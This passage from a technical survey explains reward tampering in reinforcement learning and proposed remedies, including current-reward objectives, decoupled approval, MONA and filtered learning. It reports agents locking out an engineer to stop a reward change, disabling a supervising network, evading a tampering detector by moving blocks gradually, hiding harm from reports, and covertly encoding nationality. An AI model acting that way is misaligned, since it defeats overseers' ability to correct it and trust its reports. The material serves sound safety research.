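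The difficulty is that further training changes the network's internal representation, so that a harmless and a harmful action may come to look alike. Let $\phi_i$ be the network's internal features for certified example $i$, and let $y_i$ be $+1$ if the gate should permit the action and $-1$ if it should not. The gate computes a score $v \cdot \phi_i$ and permits the action if the score is at least 0. To leave room for small disturbances, every score must be on the correct side of 0 by a margin $m$, and the length of the weight vector $v$ must not exceed a bound $W$. Balogh's theorem states that suitable weights exist if and only if

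$$W\rho \ge m,$$

where $\rho$ is the distance from zero to the nearest weighted average of the vectors $y_i\phi_i$. If harmful and harmless actions become too similar, $\rho$ shrinks and the condition fails.

After each proposed training step, the update rule looks for suitable weights. If there are none, it tries smaller steps, and if none of these works it cancels the update. Every certified judgement therefore survives any amount of further training. To extend the guarantee from the certified examples to everything the agent does, the theorem needs three more conditions:

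- The network's features depend on the input only through the role, throughout training.
- Whether an action is acceptable depends only on its role.
- The certificate contains a correctly labelled example of every role that can occur anywhere in the declared family of worlds.

The gate then permits exactly the acceptable actions, however large the agent's own reward becomes. In the workbench example, a gate that forbids walking past the last position in the corridor works equally well whether the jammed meter reads 1 or 1000, whereas a penalty would have to grow with the reading.

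Correct labels have to account for the future. When the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the agent harms nobody by doing its own task now, but it then has only harmful options on the next step. If the workbench corridor had a one-way door that led only to the switch, the certificate would have to forbid the door as well as the switch.

The coverage condition is the easiest to violate without noticing. Balogh adds a second person who can ask for water at the same time, while the old description still includes only one request. With two requests and two steps left, the agent needs both steps to serve them, but the gate lets it spend one on its own task because that was acceptable with a single request. In a version with four people, the old gate permits 96 unsafe combinations of situation and action. A limited supply of water causes similar errors. If someone put a second switch among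 the tools at the workbench and the description listed pressing it as "using a tool", the gate would let the agent jam the meter.

Balogh tested the update rule from three random starting networks, in the water world and in a second world where the agent must answer people without using a harmful word. Balogh deliberately made harmful and harmless answers look alike in training. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes and chose the same actions as an exact calculation would have. Without protection, two of the networks developed gates that forbade every action in some situations, and the third permitted harmful answers. The protection can slow learning considerably. In one run, the rule cancelled 72 of 120 updates. These worlds are tiny, and exact models supplied all the labels, so the tests show that the rule works when its conditions hold. Balogh leaves open whether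 a large language model could recover the right description from ordinary text.

Another of Balogh's trials comes closer to reward tampering. After training, the agent gained an action that hid the consequences of neglecting a request. When the measure of harm was based on reports, the agent used this action almost constantly. Reported harm was zero, but real harm was about 22 times the unavoidable level. When the measure was based on the observed state of the person who had made the request, real harm stayed at the unavoidable level. A fixed description protects against tampering only if it relies on information the agent cannot falsify.

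The guarantee also assumes that the agent cannot alter the gate or the update rule. In a simpler version of the water world, the agent could switch off the network that supervised its training, and it preferred to do so when helping earned less than about 82 per cent of the reward for its own task. Balogh has no general result on whether an agent that could remove its gate would keep it.

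## Objectives under which tampering brings no gain

A gate protects the reward process only while the agent cannot remove the gate. Designers can instead leave every action available, including pressing the switch, and change what the agent maximises so that it gains nothing by pressing the switch.

### Scoring the future by the present reward function

An agent that maximises observed reward scores each future step by the reward parameter that will be in force at that step. Under current-reward-function optimisation, it scores all future steps by the parameter in force now. At step $k$ it maximises

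$$\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma^{t-k}R(s_t,a_t;\theta_k)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma^{t-k}R(s_t,a_t;\theta_t).$$

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. The incentive to tamper disappears because $\theta_k$ is already fixed when the agent chooses its action at step $k$, so no action can change the function used to score the plan.

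At the workbench, the present setting is *intact*, which is also the one the designer intended, so each plan now scores its intended return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 80 for always working, 76.1 for pressing the switch and then working, and 0 for pressing it and then idling. The agent still predicts that a jammed meter will read 1, but that reading no longer counts. Compared with always working, pressing now loses at least

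$$0.8\,\frac{1-\gamma^5}{1-\gamma},$$

which is positive at every discount factor and approaches 4 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A penalty for leaving the bench had to grow without limit as the agent became more patient, whereas this objective needs no adjustment.

The loss comes entirely from the walk. If the switch were on the bench and the agent could press it while working, the agent would score 80 either way and might press it for no particular reason.

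The calculation also assumes that the switch changes the reward function. If the switch instead falsifies the input to a separate reward program, the current program would still return 1 for a jammed meter, so pressing is again worth 95.1.

### Agents that protect their reward function and agents that don't

When θ changes, the agent starts to maximise something else and may undo its own work. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, it could push rocks into the goal area for a while, then remove them to make room for diamonds. Economists and decision theorists call such behaviour time-inconsistent (TI). Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent by how they plan for it. A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will serve whatever θ is at that time. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will always pursue its current goal.

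Suppose the meter pays 0.8 for product A, and in ten steps an engineer will come to make it pay for product B instead. The agent can spend one step locking the door. By the present function, B is worth nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two agents value their options as follows:

| | Leaves the door open | Locks the door |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | 7.6 | 79.2 |
| TI-ignoring | 80 | 79.2 |

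The TI-considering agent correctly predicts that it will switch to B after the engineer's visit, so it locks the engineer out. The TI-ignoring agent predicts that it will keep making A whatever the engineer does, so locking the door would only waste a step. Once the engineer has changed the meter, the TI-ignoring agent makes B.

If the visitor is a vandal, the TI-considering agent is better, because the TI-ignoring agent would let the vandal in too. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Designers who expect to find mistakes in their first reward function have good reason to prefer the TI-ignoring agent.

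Everitt and colleagues argue that, under three assumptions, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. First, the function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, the function must carry no information about how the world will develop, or the agent might alter it to see how the user reacts. Third, it must score what happens in the world and not the later settings of θ. A TI-ignoring agent needs only the first and third assumptions, because it plans as if it would never see the later settings. Under those two, it has no reason to influence the reward function at all.

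Their rocks-and-diamonds example shows the difference. The initial function wrongly rewards rocks, a visit to the user corrects it, and the direct route passes the user. They worked out what an optimal agent of each kind does:

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Observed reward | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, TI-considering | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and collects rocks |
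| Current function, TI-ignoring | Passes the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone, and collects diamonds |

The TI-ignoring agent does what the designer wanted partly because of where the user stands. It has no reason to seek or avoid correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would collect rocks.

An agent that treats the intended parameter $\theta_*$ as an unknown fact, and maximises its expectation of the intended reward, would go to the user straight away. It has an incentive to make the user's data informative, which usually suits the designer, though Everitt and colleagues note that it might forcibly interrogate the user to learn more. Because the agent never observes the intended reward, it cannot learn from data how the user's behaviour depends on $\theta_*$, so a designer must specify this. If the specification is wrong, the agent may treat a genuine correction as uninformative.

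### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

A designer could remove the gain from forged inputs by making the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, the designer can reward the agent only while it follows that policy, so the agent gains nothing by forging its inputs. But a designer who can write down such a policy might as well install it directly.

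A more practical idea, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to apply the reward function to the agent's *beliefs* about the world. An agent that plans with a model keeps a summary $B_t$ of what it has learned, such as a probability for each possible state, and its reward becomes $R(B_t;\theta)$. In the gridworld, the agent can still tape fake diamonds to its camera, but it knows that it has done so, so its belief about the number of real diamonds stays the same and its reward does too. Likewise, an agent that has jammed the meter knows that idling produces nothing.

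This requires the agent's beliefs to keep track of the task. If the agent learns its model by predicting observations, representing real diamonds improves the predictions only if the diamonds affect something the agent might observe later. In the gridworld they do, because the agent can clear its camera again by adding a fifth fake. At the workbench, the jam is permanent, so if the meter is the agent's only source of information about its output, a model that stops representing products still predicts every later reading correctly. With a second source, such as a count of finished products, keeping track of them would improve the model's predictions.

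The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed. A TI-considering agent may therefore resist further training of its model, while a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to, provided that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Either agent can still game the reward function by seeking out beliefs that the function misinterprets.

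Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring optimisation of the current reward function. Under their assumptions, an agent with this objective gains nothing from either kind of tampering.

### Leaving one path out of the score

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed path-specific objectives in 2022. The designer marks a variable in a causal diagram that the agent should not use as a means to an end, and the agent maximises only the effects of its actions that do not pass through that variable.

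In the workbench diagram, the plan $d$ affects the return $U$ through the agent's activity $W$ and through the meter's setting $\Theta$. Let $d_0$ be a default plan, say to work throughout. The agent then maximises

$$U\big(W(d),\,\Theta(d_0)\big),$$

which combines the activity under the plan it is considering with the setting the meter *would have had* under the default. Under the default the meter stays intact, so pressing the switch and then working scores 76.1, the same as before.

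The engineer's visit shows how this differs from using the present function. Under the default plan the door stays open, so $\Theta(d_0)$ rewards product A for ten steps and B after that. The agent gains nothing by locking the door, but it plans for the change and might order materials for B in advance, whereas a TI-ignoring agent would order materials only for A.

The objective depends on the designer marking the right variable and on a model that can predict what would have happened under the default. Everitt and colleagues describe a related agent that maximises the reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a safe policy. They point out that this agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if the agent finds a dangerous way of working and the user lowers the reward for it, the agent ignores the change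 because the safe policy would never have prompted it. The objective also does not prevent the agent from damaging the marked variable as a side effect.

### Which learning algorithms notice interference

All the agents above plan with a model whose objective the designer has chosen. Many systems instead learn action values from experience, and their designers may not know whether the resulting agent is closer to TI-considering or TI-ignoring. Langlois and Everitt examined this question in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a rule for how the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose, for example because a supervisor overrides it.

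Two standard algorithms update their estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{SARSA: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ in SARSA is the next action in the agent's actual experience. Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ chooses once between two benches. At the first, work earns 0.8, but a supervisor replaces "work" with "wait" half the time. At the second, work earns 0.6 and nobody interferes. If the algorithms record the actions that really took place, Q-learning values the first bench at 8 and the second at 6, because the maximum assumes that the best action will always go ahead. SARSA averages over the overrides and values the first bench at 4. So the Q-learning agent accepts supervision and the SARSA agent avoids it.

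If the Q-learning algorithm records the action the policy *chose*, it attributes the lost reward to working and also values the supervised bench at 4. Which action is logged can therefore change whether an agent learns to avoid its supervisor. Everitt and colleagues suggest more generally that some variants of SARSA may naturally be TI-considering and that Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring.

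A learner that ignores interference with its actions can still learn to tamper. A Q-learning agent that trains on the meter's readings at $\gamma = 0.99$ will learn to press the switch if it explores enough, because those readings are its reward.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, change how the learner collects its feedback. A supervisor gives each action an approval score $\delta(s,a)$ for how good it is, including its long-term consequences, so the agent needs to maximise only the approval of its next action, as if $\gamma$ were 0. An agent that receives approval for the action it has just taken can still gain by tampering, because that action may corrupt the supervisor's feedback.

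Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. It then learns only about $k$. The guarantee assumes that tampering shifts the replies to all queries by the same amount, so that in the next state $s'$ the agent receives $\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$. If $w$ stands for the policy's adjustable weights, the average update in a standard policy-gradient algorithm is proportional to

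$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_w\ln\pi_w(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_w\ln\pi_w(k\mid s)\big].$$

The second term splits into a product because $s'$ depends on $a$, which is independent of $k$. Its last factor is zero because the action probabilities sum to 1. The corruption therefore does not affect, on average, what the agent learns.

Suppose the switch is on the bench, and pressing it adds 10 to the supervisor's reply. The supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for pressing. An agent that asks about its own action gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing. A decoupled agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If it presses with probability $p$, the average reply is $1+10p$ when it asks about working and $10p$ when it asks about pressing, so working scores 1 higher for every $p$.

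Uesato and colleagues used a process with these same numbers to show how decoupling can fail. They ran a Q-learning version in which the policy shifts during training. When the policy favours the corrupting action, the agent both takes that action more and asks about it more, so the inflated replies coincide with questions about tampering even though neither causes the other. Giving an update more weight when the agent was unlikely to ask that question corrects for this. With this correction, the agent preferred the honest action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none without decoupling.

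A jammed meter that reads 1 for every query replaces the reply instead of shifting it, so it does not fit the assumption. The same calculation still gives an average update of zero on those steps, so the agent is not encouraged to tamper, but it learns nothing more while the meter is jammed.

Some actions raise the supervisor's replies only to questions about those actions. For instance, an agent might persuade the supervisor that pressing switches is a good idea. If pressing adds 10 only to replies about pressing, those replies average $10p$ and replies about working average 1, so training favours pressing once $p$ exceeds 10 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can tolerate such actions if they are rare, which fits this calculation, but they have not proved it.

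They tested the method in REALab, the simulated 3D world where pairs of blocks store the feedback. The agent collects apples worth 1 each and can open a door to an apple worth 10, which ends the episode. An episode counts as tampering if the number the agent reads ever differs from the recorded one by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
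| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning on decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Maximises true reward, which it receives directly | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. The agents that maximised ordinary approval didn't go looking for blocks, but they threw or carried one if they came across it while collecting apples. Decoupling then reduced tampering by a half to two thirds. The agent in the last row has nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 per cent is roughly the rate of accidental tampering.

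The detector fired in 98 per cent of episodes with an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

In these tests, a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards gave approval in place of a person, so the results show what decoupling does when the approver is good. Uesato and colleagues also used only two training runs for most agents, and the agents needed about 100 million steps, far more than a person could supervise.

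### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar kind of short-sightedness to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each step the agent maximises

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action helps later on. The agent can carry out long plans, but training encourages only plans whose individual steps the overseer thinks are good.

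By Theorem 3.1 of Farquhar and colleagues, a MONA agent acting at step $i$ has control incentives only over the current state $s_i$ and the two current rewards, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. An ordinary agent also has them over every later state and reward. The theorem follows from the causal diagram, where no later reward enters the MONA agent's objective. The theorem includes $s_i$ even though the agent's action comes too late to change it. Farquhar and colleagues informally describe a control incentive as a benefit from controlling a variable directly, which is closer to what *Agent Incentives* calls value of control than to an instrumental control incentive. Under either concept, the MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because they are irrelevant to its objective.

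Without any approval, the agent at the workbench chooses to work, because a step of work earns 0.8 now and a step down the corridor earns 0. If it were beside the switch, pressing and turning back would both earn 0, and only the overseer's approval could decide between them. If the switch were on the bench and took effect at once, pressing it would earn 1 immediately. MONA does not remove this incentive, because the tampering takes a single step. The agent may also gain by deceiving whoever approves its current action.

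Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same feedback:

- **Writing tests.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A checker rewarded correct tests but ignored how much they covered. With ordinary training the model learned to write trivial tests, which earned high observed reward for programs that failed better tests. With MONA the observed reward was lower, but the programs were better.
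- **Assessing loans.** The model summarised an application without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the stated nationality made no difference.
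- **Blocking a camera.** In a gridworld, an agent earned 1 for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to cover the camera and then scored with both. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

Blocking the camera is the example closest to reward tampering. In that example, the approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved well. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to perform well, but a longer horizon also made it more likely to block the camera.

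The overseer's approval also has to reflect whether an action seems good in advance, not how it turned out. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model completed the task from each summary, and its result served as the approval. The hidden signals returned because the frozen copy also responded to tone.

This excludes good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Suppose a better tool, five steps from the bench, raises the reward for honest work to 0.95. At $\gamma = 0.99$, fetching it is worth 85.9 to an ordinary agent, compared with 80 for staying. The MONA agent leaves the bench only if the overseer's approval of leaving exceeds the approval of working by more than 0.8, so the overseer has to know about the tool. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would probably not have learned AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players. They did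 not recommend the method for 2025 systems, because people could usually still detect and fix those systems' reward hacks.

### Filtering what the agent learns from

Current-reward-function optimisation was originally a principle for agents that plan. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* applies it to an ordinary learning algorithm by treating each new experience as a possible change to the agent's goals. The agent keeps a learned reward model $\hat R$ and learned action values $\hat Q$. When it receives a reward that $\hat R$ did not predict, it simulates two futures. In one, it trains for a while on its stored data plus the new experience, and in the other, on the stored data alone. It scores both resulting policies by

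$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\hat R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n\hat Q(s_n,a_n),$$

averaged over several runs, with $\hat R$ and $\hat Q$ as they are now. It keeps the experience only if the policy that learned from it scores at least as well.

If the agent at the workbench pressed the switch by accident, it would simulate training on the surprising reward of 1, find that the training would make it walk to the switch, and score that behaviour with the reward model it had before. Walking to the switch earns no reward under that model, so the agent would discard the experience.

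The paper proves that this works if the score is always within $\varepsilon$ of the intended return. The agent then rejects any experience that would lower the intended return by more than $2\varepsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. The reason is simply that each of the two scores can be wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\hat R$ is off by at most $\varepsilon_R$ and $\hat Q$ by at most $\varepsilon_Q$, then with exact dynamics and enough runs

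$$\varepsilon\le\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R+\gamma^n\varepsilon_Q.$$

With the gridworld settings $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, an error of 0.05 in the reward model by itself raises the threshold $2\varepsilon$ to about 1.6. These errors are maximums over *all* states and actions, including those that involve tampering, where the reward model has no data. The guarantee also applies to each experience separately, so many small losses could add up.

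In the paper's version of rocks and diamonds, a diamond in the goal area earns 1 per step and a rock earns −1, but a switch raises the observed reward for a rock to 10. The agents first trained without the switch. Once it was added, ordinary Q-learning exploited it, while the filtered learner ignored the high reward and did about as well on the intended task as an agent trained on the intended reward. The results were similar in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In one robot task, the arm could earn a bonus of 50 by staying in a small region for 15 steps, as if it were holding down a button.

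The filter's own contribution is less clear. A simpler agent with no filter kept its reward model from before the switch appeared and trained on that model's predictions instead of the observed reward. It matched the agent with access to the intended reward in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds, so the protection there came mostly from scoring behaviour by the old reward function. The filter made a clear difference in a task where a supervisor is sometimes absent. The filtered learner did well in that task, but the simpler agent's performance collapsed because its reward model had not captured the intended reward accurately enough.

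The method's protection depends on the first reward model. In one gridworld, 300 steps of training without the opportunity to hack were enough to protect every run, but without such training the filtered learner behaved like an ordinary one. Showing ten supervisors on screen instead of one, a purely visual change, made the rejections less reliable. The method does not check hacks that raise the reward by less than a threshold. It took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training in the robot tasks, and most tests gave the agent the true dynamics for its simulations.

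### Where the difficulty goes

One can object that these designs only replace the tampering problem with the problem of getting another component right. An agent that follows the current reward function needs that function to be good, one that follows its beliefs needs a good world model, and one that follows approval needs a good approver.

The experiments support this. In REALab, the approver had already learned from secure rewards. In the camera task, it had a policy that did the right thing. In the task where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, modification-considering value learning worked only with a world model that the illusion did not affect. The two language-model experiments with MONA are better evidence in this respect, because their feedback had known gaps and models given ordinary training exploited them.

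Still, moving the problem makes it easier in at least one way. If the agent maximises observed reward, the designer has to find every switch before the agent does, because missing one may be enough for the agent to tamper. An agent that scores its plans by the present function gains nothing from a switch that changes the function, even if the designer doesn't know the switch exists. The designer can also test the present function on as many described situations as they like before the agent acts.

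However, a more capable agent will find more mistakes in the reward function, and none of these objectives prevents that. Suppose the reward program mistakenly gives a reward of 0.9 for polishing scrap. An agent that follows the current function will polish scrap instead of working. If the agent is TI-ignoring, an engineer can correct the program, and the designer loses only the work the agent would have done before the correction. If it is TI-considering, it may lock the engineer out and polish scrap permanently. The harm from a mistake in the current function therefore depends heavily on whether people can still change the function.

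The difficulty with using an approver is judging single steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing steps that people can evaluate accurately and that are too small to do unacceptable harm. They expect this to be a serious constraint for agents far more capable than people, and they do not know how small the steps would have to be.

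## What results about optimal policies say about trained agents

The theorems and designs so far describe agents that are good at maximising their objective. In practice, developers run a training algorithm for a limited time and deploy the resulting network. Researchers disagree about how much we can infer about that network from the optimal policy.

### Does training produce agents that seek reward?

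Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent that seeks reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they have led to high reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button changes its network. But training has never strengthened a plan to press the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to adopt one. If the robot has come to care about tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train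 the robot to press the button instead of tidying.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want it, just as evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that want to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever coincides with reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours "get reward", "reach the goal" and "go to red things".

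Convergence theorems guarantee that certain algorithms reach an optimal policy, but they typically require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A real robot that did this would soon destroy itself. Turner adds that if human learning met such conditions, everyone would eventually travel across the world to take any drug that was rewarding enough.

The usual reply is that the optimum still matters because the algorithms move towards it. On this view, developers choose algorithms for their ability to raise reward, and better exploration and more computing power bring the results closer to the best possible. If a design is unsafe at the optimum, its designer needs a specific reason to expect training to stop short of it. Turner once defended a version of this reply when discussing his theorems about power-seeking, but later said he had been wrong. Large neural networks are not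 generally guaranteed to converge, and the optimal policy for anything like the real world is far too complex for a network to reach. So an algorithm can move towards the optimum without ever producing anything close to optimal behaviour.

Part of this disagreement is about motives, which matter less for tampering than they may seem to. If training happens to reinforce pressing the switch, the agent will press it again whether or not it represents reward as a goal. An agent that does not care about reward may also interfere with the reward process. Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want control of the button so that nobody could change its values against its will. The TI-considering agent behaves this way when it locks out the engineer.

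### What the learner has to find

We cannot infer from an optimality theorem whether the learner will ever try the tampering action. At the workbench with $\gamma = 0.99$, going to the switch is worth 95.1 and always working is worth 80, but an agent that chooses at random between its two options at every step will walk straight to the switch in only one attempt out of 32. If the agent has already learned to work, and takes each of the five steps towards the switch with a probability of only 1 per cent, it will do so in one attempt out of ten billion.

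So a lot depends on how easily an agent can tamper early in training. Learners do find easy ways to tamper, as the self-grading language models and REALab's block-moving agents did. Turner accepts that an agent that hits the button while exploring will become more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

Stepping into the corridor isn't enough either. The value of 95.1 assumes that the agent will then walk straight on, whereas a policy-gradient algorithm judges a step by what the agent earns *given its present habits*. Suppose the agent always works when it is at the bench, and turning back moves it one position. The value of leaving the bench then depends on how likely the agent is to walk on at each position in the corridor:

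| Chance of walking on | Value of leaving the bench |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 78.2 |
| 50 per cent | 79.8 |
| 60 per cent | 82.7 |
| 100 per cent | 95.1 |

Working is worth 80 in every row, so an agent that walks on half the time or less will learn to leave the bench less often, even though leaving is the optimal action. If it stops leaving before its behavior in the corridor changes, it ends up working honestly for reasons unrelated to the optimal policy.

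If the designers lock the corridor during training, exploration cannot find the switch, and every policy that works is optimal, including one that would walk to the switch as soon as somebody unlocked the door. These policies all earn the same reward in training, so the deployed agent's behaviour depends on how the network generalises. Turner's point about equally strong selection applies here. It doesn't apply if the corridor is open in training and the agent explores it, because the agent can then get high readings without honest work, and training favours high readings.

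Anyone who predicts tampering from an optimality theorem therefore has to show either that training will reach the tampering action often enough to reinforce it, or that behaviour learned without tampering will generalise to it. Predicting honesty on Turner's grounds requires showing that neither will happen. Decoupled approval and MONA affect these conditions by changing which actions training reinforces.

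Turner no longer applies one of his arguments to language models. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to start early in training, before the agent had learned anything about reward. But language models learn about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that this training could strengthen.

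### When the optimum solves the task and the learner does not

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, single-author preprint, November 2026) describes an experiment in which training produces worse tampering than the optimal policy would. A reward may therefore be unsafe to train on even if tampering gains the agent little reward.

Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, in a gridworld called DoorKey-8x8. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step $t$ earns $1 - 0.9t/640$, and failing earns nothing. An untrained agent rarely gets there, so Metoyer added a second reward modelled on biological needs. The agent has three needs, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, which start at 0.5 and grow a little at every step up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view reduces the first, picking something up reduces the second, and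 opening or closing the door reduces the third. The total drive is

$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2,$$

and the added reward at step $t$ is the amount by which the drive falls, $D_t - D_{t+1}$.

One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing, but in the tampering condition it sets all three needs to zero. Taking it at the start earns a reward of $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. Metoyer classifies this as tampering with the reward function's input, because the action changes the need levels but not the function that uses them.

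The agent cannot get rich this way. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the added reward comes to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}(D_{T-1} - D_T)$$

$$= D_0 - (1-\gamma)\big(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\big) - \gamma^{T-1}D_T.$$

The drive is never negative, so the two subtracted terms cannot raise the total above the starting drive of 0.75. This cap holds for every policy, however often the agent presses. It is also the most an agent can earn in total if it fails the task.

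Metoyer then computed what an agent can earn by solving the task. On each of 200 sampled layouts, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the best route that combined one or two presses with a walk to the goal earned at least 1.46. An optimal agent with full knowledge of the layout would therefore reach the goal on all 200.

For a smaller grid, Metoyer computed the optimal policy by value iteration. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, the optimal agent presses once, at the start. If they grow by 1/40, it presses at the start and again just before the goal. It solves the task in both cases. Tampering adds only 0.012 to its return at the slower rate and 0.048 at the faster one.

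These gains are small because the added reward is almost a potential-based shaping bonus. With a potential of $-D$, the bonus would be $D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}$, and the intermediate drives would cancel. The actual reward lacks the factor $\gamma$, so the agent gains slightly by keeping its needs low on the way. It also gains by finishing with low needs, so a second press just before the goal can increase its return.

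The trained agents did not behave this way. Metoyer did 20 training runs in each of four settings, each run with a different random seed. The settings combined the two growth rates with advantage normalisation on or off. Advantage normalisation is a common option that rescales each batch of learning signals to a standard size.

| Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with the tampering action | Solved without it |
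|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Altogether, the agent solved the task in 2 of 80 runs when the tampering action was available, compared with 71 of 80 when it was not. In a second gridworld, where the agent has to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, it succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action available and 20 of 20 without it.

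These agents' choices stayed close to random throughout, so it would be misleading to say that they learned to tamper. An agent that picked uniformly among seven actions would press on 14.3 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed on 6 to 10 per cent at the slower growth rate and 19 to 27 per cent at the faster one. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of episodes. They still collected 93 to 96 per cent of the capped reward, because an occasional press is enough to keep the needs low.

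Designers may be better off with no added reward than with one the agent can trigger itself. With normalisation on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding a reward the agent could not trigger raised this to 20 of 20 at the slower growth rate, and making that reward tamperable reduced the number of successful runs to 1 of 20.

Metoyer also charged the agents for each press, at the slower growth rate with normalisation on:

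| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1 per cent |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3 per cent |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 per cent |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 per cent |

On the small grid, the optimal agent stops tampering once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114 at this growth rate, or 0.035 at the faster one. With a penalty of 0.1, the trained agents learned the task in every run, although more slowly than without the tampering action. Metoyer had expected them to keep tampering at 0.1 and only 3 of 20 to succeed. Metoyer tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1, so the results don't show how closely the trained agents' threshold matches the optimal agent's. The small-grid calculation also omits the need to explore, so the threshold in the real task may be higher.

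Metoyer's untested explanation for PPO's failure is that a nearly random agent already collects most of the capped reward. The main thing it can still learn from that reward is when to press, and the frequent small rewards for pressing make it hard to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs are consistent with this. All but one of the 80 tampering runs reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 of the 2 million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before losing it. These agents had found both the switch and the goal through exploration, but they did not learn to reach the goal reliably.

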